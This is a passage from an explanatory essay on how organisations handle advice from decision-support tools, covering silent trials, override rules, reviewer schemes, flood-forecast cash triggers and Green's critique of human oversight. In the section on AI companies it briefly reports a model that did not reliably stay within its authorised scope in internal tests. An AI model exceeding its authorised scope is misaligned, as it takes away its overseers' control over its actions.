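Refusing to use the tool can also deprive staff of some of the best evidence for their complaint. If the records show a high score at two o'clock, followed by a rejected request for another nurse, they show that managers had a warning and turned it down. If the charge nurse protests by no longer opening the list or asking for help, a later inquiry will find neither the score nor the request, and managers can say that staff weren't using the tool.

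Using the tool also exposes her, since the log shows that she saw the warning and the patient got no extra care, but may not show that she had no power to provide it. She could reasonably prefer not to look, although that also carries legal risk. A written objection naming whoever turned down the request would protect her better than silence. The OpenAI employees who urged managers to call the police objected rather than stop reviewing accounts.

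Refusal can also deprive people who use advice selectively of the tool's support for their decisions. If colleagues stopped running the tool for the caseworker who accepted only the advice she agreed with, she would make the same 1,000 decisions but have to defend them with her own reasons.

An organisation may have a good reason to require staff to use a tool whose advice it doesn't act on, for example during shadow running. Refusals then don't change any current decisions, but they can spoil the comparison that later decisions will depend on. If the busiest wards stop entering data, the tool will be tested mostly on quiet ones. Staff can't tell such a trial from pointless form-filling unless someone explains what it is for and when it will end.

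## Which rules make advice count without making it binding?

An organisation can let staff and managers reject a tool's advice but still require them to respond to it, such as by explaining why they rejected it or letting a colleague decide. It can set such rules before the tool's launch, at the moment of decision, or after the results come in.

### Running the tool silently first

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a kidney model through shadow running before any clinician relied on it. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that often goes away by itself, to predict which kidneys will need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model scored an AUC of 0.90 on past cases (guessing scores 0.5). From August to December 2020, researchers recorded its predictions for new patients and hid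 them from the clinical team. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more often had trouble on the right side. Adjusting for both barely helped. The main problem was the file format: the model had learned from JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. Because the team had now used these patients to repair the model, it needed new ones to test the repair, and in a second silent trial the model scored 0.91. (It still flagged almost half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.)

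Shadow running also allows a fair comparison between the tool and staff, based on the cases where they disagree. If a caseworker is right in 70% of her cases and the tool in 80%, a shadow trial of about 300 cases, with some 110 disagreements, would have an 80% chance of showing that the tool is more accurate at the usual level of statistical significance.

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the advice. Clinicians at Penda Health in Nairobi, for example, at first took little notice of alerts that Penda's reviewers thought were good. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found in the patients. The review also found no formal guidelines for running silent trials.

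A hospital should set guidelines in advance for who sees the silent tool's most extreme scores and what that person may do, because the tool may flag a patient whom the ward seems to have overlooked. If the researchers step in, they spoil part of the comparison, but if they don't, the patient may die even though the tool recorded a warning.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Once a tool is live, an organisation can require people to record their own judgement before they see the advice. The record is a good approximation of D₀, the decision a person would have made without the tool, so the organisation can measure influence as well as adherence. It can also see whether someone accepts only the advice that matches their recorded judgement.

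It is less clear that deciding first leads to better decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) analysed results from 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation straight away, while others had to take an extra step, such as deciding for themselves first.

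| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Advice straight away | Advice with an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The extra step more than tripled correct answers on questions the AI got wrong, and didn't reduce overall accuracy. But people who had no AI still did much better on those questions. The experiment combined several kinds of extra step and found no significant differences among them, so it doesn't show that deciding first works best.

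Professionals may be more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings took no longer than those who saw them from the start, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they rejected a lot of good advice. The other group did only slightly better, because they also followed the AI's mistakes.

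Confidence probably explains some of this stubbornness. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 participants had given a different answer from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower, after adjusting for which answers were correct.

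An organisation that mainly wants to measure how much the tool changes decisions could ask staff for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases rather than in every case. Staff who know that advice is coming may still put little effort into their first answer, so the organisation should compare those answers with the ones from shadow running.

### Asking for reasons

Presumptive rules require people to record a reason whenever they depart from the advice. The effect of these rules depends on how much trouble giving a reason causes the person who gives it. Polish clerks rarely departed from their software's advice, while Kentucky's judges, who could give a brief reason, drifted back towards their old habits.

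Few organisations know whether written reasons improve decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan lists them, along with a supervisor's approval for overrides, among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Some indirect support comes from research cited by Adensamer and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias. But if staff must give reasons only when they depart from the advice, agreeing is always less work. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would reduce that difference.

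A reason is useful if somebody else can check it, as they could with "He is on dialysis" but not with "clinical judgement". Most good reasons are of three kinds, and each calls for a different response.

- The tool lacks a fact. If the same fact keeps coming up, the organisation should consider adding it to the model.
- The tool has a fact wrong, such as another family's records. Someone needs to correct the data, and to check whether other scores have the same fault.
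- The decision-maker accepts the forecast but wants a different action. That is a disagreement with whoever set the threshold, and the two should settle it directly.

A presumptive rule can also apply to managers. Suppose a charge nurse asks for another nurse because the software has flagged three patients, and her manager refuses. If the manager must reply within an hour and record why, the hospital can later tell whether there was no nurse to send or nobody took the list seriously. Nurses who have stopped reading the list because their requests go nowhere would also have a reason to start again, which they would not get from a rule that demanded reasons only from nurses.

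### Sending disagreements to a reviewer

The organisation could let a decision stand when the caseworker and the tool agree, and have someone else decide when they disagree, rather than asking whether her reason for disagreeing is good enough.

1. She and the tool agree in 620 of 1,000 cases, and 560 of those decisions are correct.
2. They disagree in the other 380. The tool is right in 240 and she is right in 140.
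3. A reviewer who picks the right answer in 75% of the disagreements gets 285 of them right.
4. The total is 560 + 285 = 845 correct decisions.

That compares with 700 if she always keeps her own answer and 800 if she always follows the tool. If the reviewer is right in a share v of the disagreements, the total is 560 + 380v, which exceeds 800 only when v is more than 240 ÷ 380, or about 63%.

| Reviewer's accuracy on disagreements | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
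|---|---|
| 50% (tossing a coin) | 750 |
| 63% | 800 |
| 75% | 845 |
| 90% | 902 |

Below 63%, the organisation would do better to follow the tool and save the reviewer's time. Even with a perfect reviewer, only 940 decisions would be correct, because the caseworker and the tool make the same mistake in 60 cases and nobody reviews them.

Loyalty to a colleague may well push a reviewer's accuracy below 75%. Suppose she automatically backs her colleague in three disagreements out of ten and judges the rest with 75% accuracy. The total drops to about 802, which removes nearly all of the benefit. If she automatically backed the tool in three out of ten instead, the total would fall less, to about 832, because the tool is usually right when the two disagree. The reviewer should therefore see both answers without knowing whose they are. Many breast screening programmes in Europe already have a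 third reader settle disagreements between two radiologists.

Referral should also be automatic. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who had recorded a diagnosis first were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If a hospital relies on staff to request a second review, those most committed to their first answer may be the least likely to request one.

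The method takes 380 reviews to get 45 more correct decisions than the tool alone, or one for every eight or nine reviews. If there were time for only 100 reviews, and the tool's answer stood in the remaining disagreements, about 812 decisions would be correct. The reviews might be worthwhile when the decision is whether to investigate a family, but probably not when it is about a small grant.

### Letting people adjust the advice a little

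People accept a tool more readily if they can change its advice, even if only slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had 288 people predict the percentile ranks of 20 high school students in a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who couldn't alter the model's predictions, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule half of the predictions. Participants who had either option also made more accurate predictions.

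A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far people could adjust the model's predictions. Of those who couldn't adjust them, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. On average, people who chose the model used only about half of the adjustment allowed, or slightly more. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied and more willing to use an algorithm again.

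These participants did better because they accepted the model's predictions, not because they improved them. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so they had little to add. In most workplaces, some people have relevant information that the tool doesn't use, and a limit on adjustments can stop them from using it. Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of 5 days and the doctor may adjust the prediction by at most one day. If she knows that the patient has nobody at home to help him up the stairs, 6 days may be far too short. The hospital should let her exceed the limit if she records that fact.

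Limits also suit numbers better than yes-or-no decisions. Permission to change a dose of fluids by 10% would have been no use to Adam Hart, the nurse with the dialysis patient. (Zara raised adherence without any limit, by drawing managers' attention to revenue.)

### Checking overrides and switching the tool off

To find out whether overrides were right, the organisation has to compare them later with what happened, because these rules don't show that by themselves.

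Suppose staff override a tool 200 times in a year and are right 102 times, about what chance would give. In 80 of the overrides they cited a fact the tool lacked, and they were right in 60 (75%). In the other 120 they cited their experience, and they were right in 42 (35%). The organisation should keep allowing overrides that cite a missing fact and send those that cite experience to a reviewer.

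The organisation should also check a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted, or it will find only the mistakes that staff objected to. Green suggests looking for racial disparities in overrides too. The results are more useful for changing the rules than for grading individual staff, who may each have too few cases, as the bail judges did. Some decisions prevent the organisation from learning the outcome. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant can't see whether they would have repaid. In such cases, the organisation could approve a few borderline cases at random.

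Poor results should eventually lead an organisation to withdraw the tool, but people who have bought or built software are reluctant to give it up. Setting an end date helps because someone must then decide to keep the tool. For example, the rule might be that the tool is switched off on 31 December unless a named manager shows that it has met targets set before its launch. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke's innovation institute sets such targets before it develops a model, using standard practice as the comparison. The institute also measures the workload a model creates, such as alerts per shift. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations retire models in practice.

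If a hospital judges an alert tool by the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, it may withdraw the tool because it works. Suppose 40 of every 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without help, and staff who respond to the alerts prevent this in 20 of them. The hospital will then record only 20% of alerts as correct, the same as if the alerts had become half as accurate. To find out which has happened, it needs a comparison group of patients whose alerts are temporarily hidden from staff, if it can justify hiding them.

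A withdrawal rule can also cover tools whose advice nobody uses. If managers have not acted on a staffing score for six months, they should have to start acting on it or stop asking nurses to enter the data.

### Paying out on a flood forecast

Under a trigger rule, people decide in advance how to act, so they have no choice left to make when the trigger is met. This can help when there is no time to argue. In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, used such a rule to pay poor families in Bangladesh before a flood arrived.

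UN officials approved the plan in advance in late June, according to PreventionWeb's *Flood 2020, trigger analysis*. The plan covered five districts along the Jamuna River. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* describes its three parts: a forecast with thresholds, a list of actions, and money set aside for them. The UN's emergency fund had committed up to $80 million to such schemes, including over $5 million for Bangladesh (United Nations, 2020).

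The trigger had two stages, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. A forecast of the river's flow started preparations ten days before a predicted one-in-five-year flood, and a second forecast released the money five days before the peak. More than 23,000 households each received 4,500 taka by mobile phone, about what they spent on food in two weeks. The flood was one of the worst in decades and lasted over a month on average.

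WFP's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* states that the money arrived 100 days earlier than its aid had after the 2019 floods. An independent evaluation by the Centre for Disaster Protection, which the paper summarises, found substantial benefits for food security, wellbeing and the protection of belongings. This is good evidence that early cash helps when a flood comes, but one flood can't show how often the trigger would pay out needlessly or fail to pay when it should. WFP sent forecast-based cash to the same river basin again in 2024, and Christian's *Forecast Based Anticipatory Action Impact Evaluation 2024* documents the survey for another evaluation.

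Whether to accept false alarms depends on what they cost. Let p be the chance that a severe flood follows the trigger. As an invented example, suppose that a payment before a flood does twice as much good as the same payment afterwards, and that a payment does half as much good if no flood comes. Paying early is better than waiting if:

2p + 0.5 × (1 − p) > 1

This is true when p is more than one in three. If a payment on a false alarm did no good at all, p would have to be more than one in two. Cash suits a trigger rule because very poor households benefit from it even in a dry year, although the fund then has less left for the next flood. Moving 23,000 families out of their homes on a false alarm would cost far more, so it should require a more certain forecast. Preparing, the first of the two stages, is cheap, so it can start on an earlier and less certain forecast.

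Officials should also be free to send aid when the trigger isn't met, even if they may not withhold it once the trigger is met. A flood just below the threshold can still ruin a family, and so can one from a stream that the forecast doesn't cover.

### Thresholds at AI companies

Several AI companies have published rules that, like the flood trigger, tie action to measurements. The companies test a new model for dangerous abilities, and a bad enough result is supposed to lead to stronger safeguards, a delay or a pause. The rules give no weight to what the model itself recommends.

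The important difference is how much the decision-makers lose by following the rule. The UN had set money aside before the flood, so the officials in charge lost very little. A company that pauses loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and it can usually rewrite the rule. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, because a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge with that exception gives outsiders much less assurance, since companies are most tempted to continue when a rival is close.

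OpenAI acted on test results in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report doesn't establish whether a written threshold required the decision or managers used their judgement, so it is hard to predict what the company would do after a similar result.

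Anthropic has one policy about what its models recommend. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording any preferences about how the company develops and uses future models, but it did not promise to act on them. A first interview, with Claude Sonnet 3.6, produced requests to standardise the process and to give more support to users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic took steps on both. Those requests were easy to grant, and the company may have liked them anyway. Its response to a preference that was unwelcome or hard to grant would better show how much weight it gives these interviews.

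### Green's objection to human oversight

Most of these rules assume that people can oversee a tool if they have the right procedure. Green doubts this. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found them flawed. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that a person must have discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

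First, people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

The second flaw is that a promise of oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service likewise praised its algorithm's precision, but called it merely a "second opinion" when people criticised the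 algorithm.

Before agencies use a tool, Green wants to require them to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it, starting with experiments on ordinary people and then on practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan to use it. He thinks an agency that trusts a tool only because staff will often override it should improve the tool or drop it.

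The first flaw is not universal. As Green acknowledges, call workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors. Oversight is more likely to work when the overseer, like them, has information the tool lacks. A person can also do things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as listen to an applicant or explain a refusal in court. Experiments before launch may also lead organisations to reject tools that would have become useful. A short trial could have led Penda to drop its tool before the coaching took effect. While an agency waits for proof, its staff keep making decisions unaided, with whatever biases they have.

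These replies don't resolve the second flaw. Green points out that even effective oversight would help justify an unjust tool, because a police force could defend harmful surveillance by citing its careful reviewers. None of the rules for handling disagreements settles whether an organisation should have the tool at all, and somebody has to be answerable for that choice.

### Mapping who is responsible

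Adensamer and colleagues built a questionnaire called VerA to identify who is responsible for what when an organisation uses a decision-support tool. The organisation first lists everyone involved with the tool. It then records who carries out each task, from choosing the tool to evaluating it, and who must deal with each kind of failure and bear the consequences. It also records who has the authority to stop or change things and who can complain to whom. The default answer is "nobody", and the organisation is allowed to leave it unchanged.

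VerA then flags likely problems: tasks and responsibilities that belong to nobody, evaluators who may not be independent because they also have other duties, people who are responsible for something without having the task or the authority, and missing channels for complaints. An invented hospital might get a map like this for its deterioration alarm.

| Question | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
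| Who evaluates the alarm? | The team that manages its data | It would be judging its own work |
| Who answers for misuse of the alarm on the ward? | The charge nurse | She can't change how the ward uses it |
| Who can correct a wrong entry in the patient database? | The records office | Nurses have no quick way to reach it |
| Who deals with data protection complaints? | Nobody | Patients have nowhere to turn |

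The hospital could add its own question about who has to respond when staff act on an alert and ask for help. If nobody has to, nurses have good reason to think their leaders won't use the tool's advice.

The pandemic prevented Adensamer and colleagues from testing VerA in real organisations, so they discussed it with researchers and with representatives of Austrian workers and industry instead. They designed it for organisations with a hierarchy, and it may not suit small or informal ones. It also depends on honest answers, and even honest answers may leave out a nurse's fear of being disciplined for challenging an alert that proves correct.
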